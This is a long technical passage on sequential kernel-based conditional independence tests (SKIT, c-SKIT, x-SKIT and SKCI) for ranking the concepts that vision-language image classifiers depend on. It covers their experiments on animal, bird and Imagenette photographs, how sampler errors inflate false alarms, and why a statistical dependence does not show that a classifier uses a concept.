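They tested this idea in simulations that generated an output from three normally distributed quantities and varied the strength of one relation at a time, with 100 repetitions of up to 1,000 samples each. With a Gaussian kernel, all three tests rejected earlier when the dependence was stronger. With a linear kernel, c-SKIT never rejected, no matter how strong the relation was. A ranking by rejection time can therefore change with the kernel even if the classifier and the photographs stay the same.

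The greedy procedure adds a problem of its own, because it measures each concept against a different bar. Teneggi and Sulam sort the findings by their adjusted rejection times, meaning the round in which each reached the bar that applied to it. Suppose the logarithm of wealth grows steadily for three concepts:

| Concept | Growth per round | Round at which wealth reaches 400 | Bar that applies | Adjusted rejection time |
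|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.020 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Hooves | 0.019 | 316 | 200 | 279 |
| Tail | 0.018 | 333 | 133 | 272 |

Sorting by the last column reverses the correct order of the concepts. The procedure picks them in the correct order here, and they also reach any shared threshold in that order.

Chance also has a large effect on the order in which concepts finish. For a bettor with a small advantage who always uses the best stake, the standard deviation of the time to reach 20 is about 80% of its average, and for a threshold of 400 it is about 58%. If one concept needs 100 rounds on average to reach 20, another needs 150, and their runs are independent, the weaker concept still finishes first about a third of the time. A stake rule that has to learn from the payoffs adds more variation. In an experiment with images of digits, 100 samples were too few for c-SKIT to rank the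 digits correctly.

Teneggi and Sulam reduce this noise by repeating each test 100 times and averaging the rejection times, but they count a run that never rejects as if it had rejected in the last permitted round. With a limit of 400 rounds, a concept whose test rejects after 100 rounds in half of the runs and never in the others gets an average of 250. This is the same average as for a concept whose test rejects after 250 rounds in every run, although the second result is far more dependable.

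When they compare different models, they call a concept important if its rejection rate over these repetitions exceeds 5%. The FDR guarantee doesn't apply to a list of concepts chosen this way, since it concerns the findings of a single run. An auditor could instead average each concept's final wealth over the repetitions and apply e-BH to the twenty averages. Each average is a valid e-value even if the runs share photographs.

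More repetitions can't correct for how common a concept is. Suppose tusks and stripes change the score by the same amount when present, but tusks appear in 2% of the photographs and stripes in half. A test that compares two photographs per round gains evidence about a concept mainly when exactly one of them shows it. This happens in about 4% of rounds for tusks and 50% for stripes, so the test needs roughly 13 times as many rounds for tusks. Ranking by rejection time would therefore put tusks far below stripes, despite their equal effect on the score when present.

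## Experiments on image classifiers (2024–2026)

Nobody knows the correct importance ranking for a real classifier, so a ranking by rejection time is hard to check on photographs. Teneggi and Sulam therefore started with simulated data and artificial images in which they had chosen the dependences. They then tested eight vision-language models on three collections of photographs. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2024, and they presented the final version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, on 11 December 2024. The simulations are the same in both versions. Many of the details below about the photograph experiments come from the earlier version, and a table shows which version each main result comes from.

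### Simulated scores

The simplest experiment has no images. It draws three concept scores from normal distributions with a variance of 1. Z₁ has a mean of 1, Z₂ has a mean of −1, and Z₃ is centred on whatever value Z₁ took. The output is

Y = S(β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂Z₃ + β₃Z₃) + noise

where S is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Each test has a setting in which its null hypothesis is true:

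- SKIT: if β₂ = 0, Z₂ plays no part in the output, so the two are independent.
- c-SKIT: if β₁ = 0, Z₁ is related to the output only through Z₃, so it adds nothing once the other scores are known.
- x-SKIT: if an observation has z₃ = 0, the product Z₂Z₃ is zero whatever Z₂ is, so fixing Z₂ as well doesn't change the outputs.

In this simulation, stronger dependence led to earlier rejection. Teneggi and Sulam also found that in the three settings above, where the null hypothesis is true, all three tests with a Gaussian kernel kept the false alarm rate within the 5% limit over 100 runs. x-SKIT rejected the null hypothesis whether fixing Z₂ raised or lowered the outputs.

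One hundred runs give only a rough check on a false alarm rate of 5%. A test with a true rate of 8% would still have about an 18% chance of rejecting five times or fewer. However, the samplers in this experiment were exact, so the proofs already guarantee the false alarm rate, and the runs mainly confirm that the software works.

### A network that counts coloured digits

The second experiment uses a ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on 50,000 images to count each kind of digit. Each image is a 4 × 4 grid containing handwritten digits in various colours. On 10,000 new images, the network's rounded counts were more than 99% accurate. The tested output is the predicted number of red threes, and the concepts are the predicted numbers of the other digits.

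The images follow fixed rules. Blue twos and purple sevens are unrelated to red threes. The number of blue zeros influences the number of green fives. The number of red threes takes one of two values. The higher value has a probability of 90% if the number of orange threes times the number of green fives is at least 3, and 10% otherwise. Blue zeros are therefore related to red threes only through green fives.

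SKIT kept false alarms for blue twos and purple sevens within the limit, and it ranked these two digits last whether it had 100 samples or 1,600. With a Gaussian kernel, c-SKIT also kept false alarms within the limit for blue zeros, which add no information once the other digits are known. Its ranking was less stable than SKIT's, and with 100 samples it placed the irrelevant blue twos ahead of the green fives.

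With a linear kernel, c-SKIT almost never rejected for any digit, and it had also failed on the simulated scores. Teneggi and Sulam attribute this to the linear kernel not being characteristic. That explains why such a kernel can miss a dependence, but not why SKIT and x-SKIT worked with the same kernel. The payoff suggests a more specific reason. With a linear kernel, c-SKIT pays

κ = tanh(a × y × (z − z̃))

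where y is the output, z the real concept score, z̃ its substitute, and a a number that depends on the other scores and the earlier data. In both experiments y is practically always positive, so it can't change the sign of the payoff. The sign depends on whether z is larger than z̃, and if one ignores y, this is a coin toss. The bettor can profit only from differences in the size of the payoffs, and tanh flattens the large ones. SKIT and x-SKIT avoid the problem because their payoffs contain the difference between two outputs. Subtracting the average output first might therefore rescue the linear kernel in some cases, but a Gaussian kernel is the safer choice.

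For single images, the question was whether the number of green fives matters once the number of orange threes is fixed. The rules for generating the images give the following probabilities for the higher number of red threes:

| Orange threes | Green fives not fixed | One green five | Two green fives | Three green fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 37% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
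| 2 | 63% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

The number of green fives makes a difference in every image that contains orange threes, but in no others. In 100 runs per image, with up to 400 rounds each, x-SKIT rejected the null hypothesis quickly and in nearly every run when the image contained orange threes. When the image had none, it kept false alarms within the limit.

Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that raise a score, highlighted only the red threes in all the images shown. Teneggi and Sulam conclude that saliency maps can mislead users, since these maps would not show them that the prediction depends on green fives. They compare this with a map that highlights a face without showing whether the model responded to skin colour or sex.

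But the two methods measure different things, so both results can be correct. A perfect counter that counts only red threes would still have an output that depends statistically on the number of green fives, because images with more green fives tend to contain more red threes. x-SKIT would reject the null hypothesis for this counter too, and a map that highlights only red threes would accurately show which digits it uses. The experiment shows that x-SKIT can detect a dependence in a population of images, but it doesn't show that the network responds to green fives.

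### Eight models and two yardsticks

For the photographs, Teneggi and Sulam used three CLIP models, two models from OpenClip (an open reimplementation of CLIP), and FLAVA, ALIGN and BLIP. They built each model's classification head with its own text encoder. They repeated every test 100 times with Gaussian kernels and compared the results with those of a post-hoc concept bottleneck model.

They judged the rankings in two ways. One was rank agreement, which measures how similarly two models rank the same concepts, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It is a form of Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of concepts, weighted to penalize disagreements near the top more heavily. In the unweighted form, 0.5 means that the two rankings agree on 75% of the pairs.

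The F1 score compares the concepts that a method calls important with those that human annotators marked as present. It combines precision (the share of selected concepts that are present) and recall (the share of present concepts that the method selected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Photographs | Method | Rank agreement | F1 | Version of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
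| AwA2 (animals) | SKIT | 0.50 | 0.65 | Conference |
| AwA2 | c-SKIT | 0.46 | 0.57 | Conference |
| AwA2 | Bottleneck model | 0.36 | 0.53 | Conference |
| CUB (birds) | x-SKIT, one other concept fixed | 0.81 | 0.93 | Earlier |
| CUB | x-SKIT, two fixed | 0.82 | 0.93 | Earlier |
| CUB | x-SKIT, four fixed | 0.84 | 0.88 | Earlier |
| Imagenette (ten classes) | SKIT | 0.51 | none | Conference |
| Imagenette | c-SKIT | 0.54 | none | Conference |
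| Imagenette | Bottleneck model | 0.45 | none | Conference |
| Imagenette | x-SKIT, one fixed | 0.59 | none | Earlier |
| Imagenette | x-SKIT, two fixed | 0.56 | none | Earlier |
| Imagenette | x-SKIT, four fixed | 0.53 | none | Earlier |

The conference version gives only one pair of numbers for birds, 0.82 and 0.93, which matches the row with two fixed concepts. For Imagenette, its summary table lists 0.59 for x-SKIT, but one sentence gives a rank agreement of 0.71. In the earlier version, 0.71 is the result for a different measure, the share of concepts that two models both rate as important or both rate as unimportant.

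### Animals

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) contains 37,322 photographs of 50 species, with a list of 85 attributes for each species. Teneggi and Sulam chose the ten species that the models classified best, including zebras, tigers and giant pandas. For each species, they tested the ten most frequent attributes and ten drawn at random from those the species lacks.

Most concepts, including many absent ones, had rejection rates above 5%, so calling all of them important would have separated present from absent concepts poorly. Teneggi and Sulam instead selected each method's ten highest-ranked concepts. When ten concepts are selected and ten are present, precision, recall and F1 all equal the number of correct selections divided by ten. SKIT's score of 0.65 therefore means that on average 6.5 of its top ten concepts were present, compared with 5.7 for c-SKIT and 5.3 for the bottleneck model.

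Picking ten of the twenty concepts at random would give five correct ones on average, or an F1 score of 0.50. For a single model, the average over ten species would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. SKIT is clearly better than chance, c-SKIT only slightly, and the bottleneck model hardly at all. The earlier version also lists a score for each of the eight models. These scores average 0.65 for SKIT and 0.57 for c-SKIT, as reported, but 0.49 for the bottleneck model instead of the reported 0.53. SKIT's scores range from 0.55 for one of the OpenClip models to 0.75 for two of the CLIP models.

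A method that declared all twenty concepts important would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score would be 0.67, higher than that of any of the three methods. It would be useless for ranking concepts, but it shows that an F1 of 0.65 means little when half of the candidates are correct.

The F1 score can also treat correct results as errors. In the earlier version, Teneggi and Sulam reason that attributes a species lacks should not matter for its score. But if the test photographs show many species, flippers are good evidence against a zebra. If a classifier gives low zebra scores to animals with flippers, its output depends on "flippers", and SKIT is right to reject, but the rejection counts as an error. A failure to reject can also be correct and still count as an error. "Old world" is on the list of present attributes for zebras, but a photograph does not show which continent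 a species comes from, and a classifier may do perfectly well without that attribute.

The annotations also describe species rather than individual photographs, so a zebra's hooves count as present even if the picture shows only its head. In the earlier version's list of concepts, the entry for dalmatians is identical to the one for elephants and includes "tusks" and "tough skin". This may be a copying error in the printed list, but if the experiment used the same list, the score for dalmatians, one of the ten species, is meaningless.

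Rank agreement was 0.50 for SKIT, 0.46 for c-SKIT and 0.36 for the bottleneck model, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Teneggi and Sulam take this as a sign that different models may share a similar dependence structure despite differences in embedding size and training. They also report a classification accuracy of 99.50% for their tests and 95.11% for the bottleneck model. The first figure is the accuracy of the original classifiers, so it does not measure the quality of the explanation.

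The 100 repetitions make the rejection rates look more certain than they are. Each run of c-SKIT can use up to 800 photographs, so 100 runs can use 80,000, more than twice the number in the collection. Many runs must therefore share photographs, so a rejection rate that is stable across these runs could still change with a new collection.

### Birds

The Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Unlike AwA2, it has annotations for each photograph, covering 312 attributes such as "has orange bill", along with how certain the annotators were. This made it suitable for x-SKIT, the test for single images. Teneggi and Sulam used 100 photographs, ten from each of ten classes, and tested seven attributes that were present and seven that were absent in each photograph.

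x-SKIT's F1 score of 0.93 is the best result in the paper and far above chance. However, the experiment skipped the hardest part of the method, because human annotations replaced the concept scores and left the sampler with nothing to estimate. Teneggi and Sulam say openly that they used the annotations as an oracle, in order to check the test itself. For practical use without annotations, they suggest asking a large language model yes-or-no questions such as whether the bird has an orange bill.

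The choice of attributes also made a high score likely. The seven present attributes were those whose frequency in the bird's class most exceeded their frequency in the whole collection. Suppose 5% of all photographs show an orange bill, including every photograph of the bird's class, which makes up 0.5% of the collection. Fixing "has orange bill" then raises the class's share of the sampler's draws from 0.5% to 10%. The class scores also rise, and x-SKIT has a good chance of detecting the increase.

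An absent attribute has much less effect. Suppose another 5% of the photographs show a hook-shaped bill, and none of them belong to the class. Fixing its absence raises the share of the class only from 0.5% to 0.53%, and the test will rarely detect such a small difference in 200 rounds. Any classifier that can tell the birds apart should therefore produce many rejections for the present attributes and few for the absent ones, whichever visual features it relies on.

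The results for individual models support this reading. On the ten tested classes, CLIP's ViT-L/14 averages 97% accuracy and BLIP only 76%, yet both have an F1 score of 0.92 when one other attribute is fixed. All eight models score between 0.91 and 0.95. One would expect larger differences if the score mainly measured how well each model recognizes the attributes. The shared annotations probably also explain much of the high rank agreement, because the sampler draws from the same sets of photographs for every model.

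The F1 score fell to 0.88 with four attributes fixed instead of one. Teneggi and Sulam expected this, because one more attribute adds less when several are already known.

The selection rule here was the 5% threshold on rejection rates, which Teneggi and Sulam describe as statistically valid. But the observed rate varies by chance, so an irrelevant attribute with a true false alarm rate of exactly 5%, tested 100 times independently, would exceed the threshold about 38% of the time. Teneggi and Sulam's correction for multiple testing lowers the false alarm rate below 5%, so the actual error is probably smaller. Even so, the threshold does not limit wrongly labelled attributes to 5%.

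### Objects without annotations

Imagenette is a set of 13,394 photographs from ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, such as churches, parachutes and garbage trucks. The eight models average 98.99% accuracy on it. The dataset has no concept annotations, so this experiment comes closest to what an auditor would face in practice.

Teneggi and Sulam chose concepts with SpLiCe, which approximates an embedding by a combination of a few word vectors. For SKIT and c-SKIT, they took the top twenty words for the whole training set. They excluded words that overlap with class names, such as "gasoline", because one class is "gas pump". For x-SKIT, they tested two photographs per class, each with the ten words that SpLiCe weighted most heavily for that photograph and the four that mattered least in the bottleneck model.

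As with the animals, c-SKIT rejected the null hypothesis less often than SKIT. The top of each ranking was more stable than the bottom when the number of available photographs changed, and SKIT's rankings were more stable than c-SKIT's with few photographs. x-SKIT did not always rank the bottleneck model's least important concepts last, and the test did not always find a concept important when it had a high weight in SpLiCe.

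These observations show that the methods disagree, but without annotations nobody can tell which is right. The earlier version mentions user studies as future work, to check whether the rankings match human intuition, but a ranking can match intuition and still be wrong about the classifier.

Rank agreement is therefore the only measure available here, and it measures consistency between models, not the accuracy of the rankings. Two models trained on similar internet pictures may both have learned that a certain kind of fish usually appears in an angler's hands. "Fishing" could then rank high for both without showing whether either model relies on the hands, the water or the fish. If two models instead reach the same answer by relying on different concepts, accurate rankings should have low agreement. An agreement of 0.5 does make it unlikely that the rankings are pure noise, since unrelated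 rankings would average about 0.

The value of 0.59 for x-SKIT also doesn't show that x-SKIT is better than SKIT or the bottleneck model. It comes from twenty photographs with fourteen concepts each, including four chosen because they were unimportant according to another method. The other values come from ten classes with twenty concepts each. A list that mixes obviously relevant and obviously irrelevant concepts is easier to rank consistently.

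Two models agreed on whether a concept was important for 71% of the concepts, but this figure is also hard to judge without the share of concepts that each model called important. If each model independently called 80% of the concepts important, they would agree on 68% by chance. If each called half of them important, they would agree on 50%.

Agreement fell from about 0.8 for the birds to below 0.6. The earlier version gives two reasons: the concept scores now came from each model's own text encoder instead of from shared annotations, and the sampler had to approximate the distribution of embeddings. The two collections also differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much each reason contributed. But the drop suggests that the results for birds are a poor guide to how x-SKIT performs when a model supplies its own concept scores.

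### Replications and later use

All eight models date from before 2024, so these experiments show how the tests behaved on an older generation of encoders. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication, a comparison of the three tests on newer vision-language models, or an application to medical images, so the radiologist's lung nodule case is still only a motivating example.

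Replicating the experiments with a newer encoder would not be difficult. Teneggi and Sulam have released their code, and the procedure would stay the same because the tests require only embeddings, concept vectors and a head. Including concepts known to be irrelevant to the output, as in the digit experiment, would be more informative than repeating the comparison with annotated attributes.

According to the earlier version, the bird attributes require expertise that general-purpose models may lack. Medical terms such as "spiculation", the spiky outline of a nodule, may be at least as hard for them. If the text encoder has no good vector for a term, the test measures some other property of the image.

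The sampler also needs a large bank of images. A hospital with 1,500 suitable scans could not reach the effective number of 2,000 that Teneggi and Sulam used for c-SKIT. It would have to use a smaller number, which would make the estimate less stable, or add scans from other hospitals, whose scanners and patients may differ from its own.

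## False alarms from estimated distributions (2020–2026)

The guarantees of c-SKIT and x-SKIT hold only if the sampler is exact. Teneggi and Sulam had an exact sampler in their simulations, but they had to estimate the distributions for real photographs.

### What a small error does to wealth

Suppose grass makes no difference to the zebra score once the other concepts are known, so the null hypothesis is true. In each round, the bettor wins 1 if a photograph's real grass score is higher than its substitute and loses 1 if it is lower. With an exact sampler, both results are equally likely. If the sampler's distribution has the right shape but its centre is 0.18 standard deviations too low, the real score is higher in 55% of rounds, and the mean payoff is 0.1 instead of 0. With the best stake, which is 0.1, wealth reaches 20 after about 600 rounds, within the 800 that Teneggi and Sulam allowed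 c-SKIT.

The table shows the approximate probability that a bettor who always stakes 0.1 has reached a wealth of 20.

| Photographs | Exact sampler | Sampler with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 400 | 2% | 42% |
| 800 | 4% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 4.5% | 95% |

An exact sampler keeps the false alarm rate below 5% however many photographs the auditor collects, but with the sampler's error, more data makes a false alarm more likely. Repeating the test with the same bank of photographs doesn't help, because every repetition shares the same error. Raising the threshold to 400, as the Bonferroni correction does for twenty concepts, only delays the false alarm to about round 1,200.

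These figures are a worst case, because this bettor knows the best stake from the start. c-SKIT has to learn what to bet on, and its payoffs are usually much smaller than 1. If they average less than 0.0037, wealth typically can't reach 20 within 800 rounds, even with a stake of 1. c-SKIT therefore misses many small sampler errors for the same reason it misses weak dependence.

However, c-SKIT can detect a sampler error even if the classifier gives every photograph the same output, because its witness function compares real scores with substitutes. An auditor can therefore check the sampler by replacing the output with a constant and running c-SKIT as usual. The null hypothesis is then true, so if clearly more than 5% of runs on separate photographs reject it, the sampler is at fault. A low rejection rate is weaker evidence that the sampler is accurate, since the check may lack power.

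### The bound for fixed-sample tests

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, which appeared in a journal in 2020, limited the damage that a wrong distribution can do to a fixed-sample test. Let P be the true distribution of the concept score given the other scores, and Q the one that the sampler uses. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For the conditional randomization test with n photographs, the bound is

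P(false alarm) ≤ α + TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ)

where Pⁿ and Qⁿ are the distributions of all n scores together.

If the real scores came from Q, they would be exchangeable with the redraws, and the false alarm rate would be at most α. Replacing Q with P changes the probability of any event, including a rejection, by at most the total variation distance.

The distance grows with the number of photographs. If both distributions are normal and their means differ by δ standard deviations, the distance is 2Φ(δ√n/2) − 1, where n is the number of photographs and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For δ = 0.18, this is 0.07 with one photograph, 0.63 with 100 and 0.99 with 800. To keep the excess below 0.05 with 800 photographs, the sampler's mean must be within 0.0044 standard deviations of the true mean.

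Teneggi and Sulam used an effective 2,000 photographs, and an average over that many has a typical error of 0.022 standard deviations from chance alone. With 800 test photographs, the bound then allows the false alarm probability to exceed its intended level by about 0.25. Reducing this excess to 0.05 would take a bank of about 51,000 photographs. The bound covers the worst possible statistic, so the real excess may be much smaller, but the bank should still be far larger than the test sample.

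Berrett and colleagues have in mind fields such as genetics, where genomes are plentiful but data on who has a disease are expensive. By contrast, an auditor of a classifier can compute an output with almost no extra work once the embedding is known. Any photograph in the bank could also have been a test photograph, so the auditor has to decide how to divide the photographs between the bank and the test.

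They also propose a conditional permutation test, which is less sensitive to errors. It reassigns the existing scores among the photographs instead of drawing new ones, and chooses each arrangement with a probability proportional to the product of the densities q(score | other scores) over all photographs. In the example with the misplaced centre, the error multiplies every arrangement's product by the same factor, which cancels, so the test remains exactly valid. They prove that, for the worst-case statistic, the excess is never larger than that of the conditional randomization test. Errors that change how the concept score varies with the other scores still affect the test.

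### Why sequential tests are more fragile

The same bound applies to a sequential test with a fixed maximum of n rounds. No such bound exists if the auditor can continue the test for as long as they like. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, point out that the sampler's error must stay too small to detect as observations accumulate.

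Betting tests make this harder because they learn which differences to bet on. In a fixed-sample test, the auditor might choose a simple statistic in advance, such as the number of photographs with both grass and a high zebra score, and many sampler errors would hardly affect it. A kernel or neural network trained to detect any difference between real and substitute scores will also detect differences that come from the sampler, so a more powerful witness function needs a more accurate sampler.

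He and Sutherland prove a bound that shows how the problem builds up. Suppose that under the null hypothesis the mean payoff in round t is at most u_t instead of 0. Expected wealth then grows by at most a factor of 1 + λ_t u_t in that round. Dividing wealth by all these factors gives a quantity whose expected value never rises, so Ville's inequality applies to it, and

P(wealth reaches 1/α within T rounds) ≤ α exp(λ₁u₁ + … + λ_T u_T)

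With a stake of 0.1 and a mean payoff of 0.1, the bound on the false alarm rate grows by a factor of 1.01 per round and reaches 100% after about 300 rounds. To guarantee a rate of at most 10% over 800 rounds with this stake, the mean payoff must stay below 0.0087. An auditor who knew u_t could multiply the rejection threshold by the same factors and keep the bound at 5%, but auditors seldom know how wrong their sampler is.

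### Betting on two prediction errors

He and Sutherland also designed a test, SKCI, that doesn't need substitute scores. To test whether the zebra score depends on stripes given the other concepts, it uses one regression to predict the stripes score from the other concept scores and a second to predict the zebra score from them. Let r and s be a photograph's prediction errors for stripes and zebra. If the zebra score is independent of stripes given the other concepts and the regressions are exact, the product rs averages zero whatever the other scores are.

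The advantage of this statistic is that the errors of the two regressions multiply. If one regression is off by 0.1 and the other by 0.2, the average of rs under the null hypothesis is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A test with substitute scores has no second factor to reduce the effect of a sampler error. The fixed-sample regression test of Shah and Peters also relies on the two regression errors multiplying.

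SKCI compares two photographs, 1 and 2, with the function

h = (r₁ × r₂) × (s₁ × s₂) × k(c₁, c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the photographs' other concept scores and k is a kernel. The kernel gives more weight to photographs with similar other scores, so the test can detect a dependence that is positive for some photographs and negative for others. This is the simplest version. The full method can apply the regressions to kernel features of the scores, which lets it detect relations that don't show up as a correlation.

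New photographs arrive in batches, usually of 20, and the raw payoff for a batch is

V = (average h between new and earlier photographs) / (average h among earlier photographs + ε)

where ε = 0.000001 prevents division by zero. If all photographs have the same other scores, so that k = 1, V is roughly the new batch's average of rs divided by the earlier average. For example, averages of 0.03 and 0.04 give a payoff of 0.75. If every product rs were ten times smaller, the payoff would still be 0.71. c-SKIT has no such normalization.

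The normalization creates a new problem because the earlier average is close to zero under the null hypothesis, and dividing by it can produce extreme values. An earlier average of 0.002 and a new one of −0.01 give a payoff of −4. A bettor with a stake of 0.5 would then end up in debt, but Ville's inequality requires that wealth never be negative.

He and Sutherland therefore cut off payoffs at −1. This alone would make the game unfair. If the raw payoff were equally likely to be 3 or −3, cutting it off would leave 3 or −1, with an average of 1. So they first subtract a shift γ:

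payoff = max(V − γ, −1)

where γ is the smallest number, zero or more, for which the payoff's average under the null hypothesis is at most zero. In this example, γ = 2 and the payoffs become 1 and −1.

In practice nobody knows the distribution of V under the null hypothesis. He and Sutherland approximate it with a normal distribution centred on zero and estimate its spread from the previous batch, which they keep out of the training data for one round. The required shift is 0.004 for a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.10 for 1, and 0.62 for 2. They choose the stake and the kernel k together, using the pair that would have maximized the growth of log wealth on earlier batches.

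The guarantee is exact only for an ideal version that computes the shift from the true distribution. The practical version has an approximate guarantee, even with the correct regression for the concept. With an exact sampler, c-SKIT therefore has the stronger guarantee.

The theory for the practical version is also of little numerical use. He and Sutherland bound the mean payoff under the null hypothesis by a sum of three terms. One is proportional to the product of the two regression errors. The other two are proportional to 1/(bε) and 1/(bε²), where b is the batch size, and they don't shrink as the regressions improve. With b = 20 and ε = 0.000001, 1/(bε²) is 50 billion. He and Sutherland conclude that the excess error is controllable over a limited period if the regressions are accurate enough, but at these settings the bound is too large to support this conclusion, so the case for the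 test rests on its experiments.

### How it compared with earlier tests

He and Sutherland compared SKCI with the e-CRT of Shaer and colleagues and with two tests by Pandeva and colleagues: DAVT, which uses a neural network as its witness function, and EC2ST, which trains a classifier to tell real data from data with substitutes. They ran most experiments 100 times under three conditions: the true conditional distribution was known, estimated from 3,000 separate observations, or learned as the data arrived. When the distribution was known, all four tests controlled false alarms in the simulations. The table describes the results when it was learned.

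| Problem | SKCI | Earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data, 19 variables held fixed | Stable error rate, power rises quickly | Some have higher error rates |
| Dependence whose sign varies, three dimensions | Reliable power, reasonable error rate | Miss the dependence, have severe error inflation, or both |
| Simulated brain cells of a rat | Tight error control, strong power | DAVT and EC2ST have extreme error rates; e-CRT controls errors but is much slower |
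| Shape of an object in an image | Much better error control | Error rates quickly approach 100% |
| Car insurance prices | Conservative error rate, competitive or better power | DAVT and EC2ST have error rates near 100%; e-CRT has low power |

The first problem has the same size as a c-SKIT test with twenty concepts. In longer runs on simulated data where the null hypothesis was true, most of SKCI's false alarms came early, and their number then levelled off. This is probably because the regressions improve as data arrive, unlike a sampler built from a fixed bank.

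Part of SKCI's advantage probably comes from the samplers He and Sutherland gave the other tests. These samplers assume a normal distribution with constant spread, but in the image problem they replaced a label for the object's shape, which takes only a few values. A classifier can easily distinguish such a label from a normally distributed substitute, so the other tests' high error rates are weak evidence of how they would perform with a sampler suited to labels.

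The insurance experiment probably makes SKCI look more reliable than it is. It tests whether prices depend on the share of minority residents in a neighbourhood once the drivers' risk is known, and it combines the results for several companies in each state by majority vote. If nine companies' tests were independent and each had a false alarm rate of 20%, a majority would reject in only 2% of cases. However, voting can't explain an error rate near 100%.

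He and Sutherland did not test concept scores or include c-SKIT in their comparison. Their closest experiment tested whether a full picture reveals more about an object's shape than a cropped view. Applying SKCI to concepts would be straightforward, because it needs only the output and the concept scores that c-SKIT already uses. A budget of 800 photographs would provide 40 batches. SKCI could not replace x-SKIT, which tests a single image.

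### How a wide density estimate weakens the conditioning

If c-SKIT's sampler matches photographs too loosely on the other concepts, the test becomes more like SKIT's unconditional test. Grass may then appear important only because zebras stand on it.

The number of concepts makes a loose match hard to avoid. Suppose the k other concept scores are independent and normally distributed, and the new photograph is close to the average. If the sampler uses an effective number of n_eff photographs from a bank of n, the photographs it picks reflect only a share

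√(1 − (n_eff/n)^(2/k))

of the new photograph's deviation from the average in each concept. The table below uses Teneggi and Sulam's values for Imagenette, n_eff = 2,000 and n = 9,469.

Suppose the zebra score depends only on stripes, and that grass has a correlation of 0.6 with stripes but none with the remaining concepts. Grass is then irrelevant given the other concepts. But when a photograph has many stripes, its real grass score tends to be higher than the substitute, because the substitute only partly accounts for the stripes. A bettor can exploit this difference in a game of +1 or −1.

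| Other concepts | Share reflected | Mean payoff for grass | Rounds to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.008 | about 100,000 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.10 | about 570 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.15 | about 265 |
| 19 | 39% | 0.19 | about 175 |

With one other concept, the error is negligible. With five, the mean payoff is about 0.1, the value in the example at the start. Real concept scores are correlated, so nineteen of them behave like fewer independent ones, and c-SKIT's payoffs are smaller than those in this game. But the direction of the error is clear, and reducing n_eff doesn't help much. Even with an n_eff of only 50 photographs, which would make the estimate erratic, the share for nineteen concepts would be just 65%.

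Tests that sort the data into bins have the same weakness. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) studies a test that puts observations with similar values of the conditioning variables in the same bin and shuffles within each bin. The test's false alarm rate is approximately correct if the distribution of at least one of the two tested variables hardly changes within a bin.

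For twenty concepts, a regression may work better than a density estimate. If the relations between concept scores are roughly linear, the auditor can predict the grass score from the other nineteen and add a randomly chosen prediction error to get a substitute score. With 9,469 photographs, the prediction would typically be off by about 0.05 standard deviations of the remaining variation, and the test would need thousands of rounds to exploit that error. If the relations are far from linear, this method will be wrong in a different way, so the check with a constant output is still worthwhile.

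### Unlimited draws in x-SKIT

An analyst who wants x-SKIT to reject the null hypothesis can keep drawing samples until the test detects a trivial difference between the two output distributions, even one that exists only in the bank of photographs.

Suppose 2,000 photographs in the bank match the image in question on the fixed concepts S, and 500 of them also match on concept j. If j is irrelevant, the 500 are in effect a random selection from the 2,000, but their average output will still differ from the average of all 2,000 by about 0.04 standard deviations by chance. x-SKIT draws from these two groups repeatedly, so it can eventually detect the difference. Suppose the payoff in each round is 1 when the draw with j fixed has the higher output and −1 when it has the lower one (or the reverse, if the 500 happen to average lower). The mean payoff would then be about 0.02, and wealth would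 reach 20 after roughly 12,500 rounds. The proof of validity is correct, but it applies to the distributions in the sampler, which are almost never identical in a finite bank.

Teneggi and Sulam's limit of 200 rounds makes such a false alarm unlikely, but it doesn't protect against larger errors. When they had no annotations, they used the same effective number of 2,000 photographs regardless of how many concepts they fixed. With the Imagenette bank, by the formula above, the sampler reflects about 98% of the image's stripes when it draws the remaining scores given stripes alone, but about 89% when the auditor also fixes an irrelevant concept. Concepts that tend to appear with stripes, such as hooves, then have different scores in the two sets of draws, and the zebra score may differ too, even though the added concept is irrelevant.

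Because draws take so little compute, the auditor can calculate the average output with and without concept j as precisely as they like and report the difference, so that readers can judge whether it is large enough to matter. It remains uncertain whether another bank would have given the same result, but the auditor can test this directly when the photographs have yes-or-no annotations. They split the photographs that match the image on S into those with and without the attribute, then apply the two-sample test of Shekhar and Ramdas. Each photograph is used only once, so the auditor has to find more photographs to get more evidence.

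## Whether the classifier uses the concept (2019–2026)

A correct rejection by SKIT or c-SKIT shows that the output and the concept score vary together in the chosen population of images (for c-SKIT, given the other scores). But an auditor who asks whether a classifier uses grass usually wants to know whether removing only the grass from the picture would change the output. A rejection does not establish this, because an output can depend statistically on a concept that has no influence on it, as in the example of the perfect counter of red threes.

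### A cow detector that ignores grass

Suppose a classifier detects cows perfectly and ignores grass. Of 1,000 photographs, 450 show a cow on grass, 50 show a cow elsewhere, 50 show grass without a cow, and 450 show neither. Cows and grass each appear in half of the photographs, and 90% of the photographs with one also show the other.

The classifier outputs "cow" for 90% of the photographs with grass and 10% of those without, so SKIT will quickly reject the null hypothesis. Suppose a bettor compares two photographs per round and bets that if only one shows grass and only one is classified as "cow", they are the same photograph. This bettor wins 40.5% of rounds, loses 0.5%, and breaks even in the rest. With a stake of 0.5, the bettor's wealth reaches 20 after about 19 rounds.

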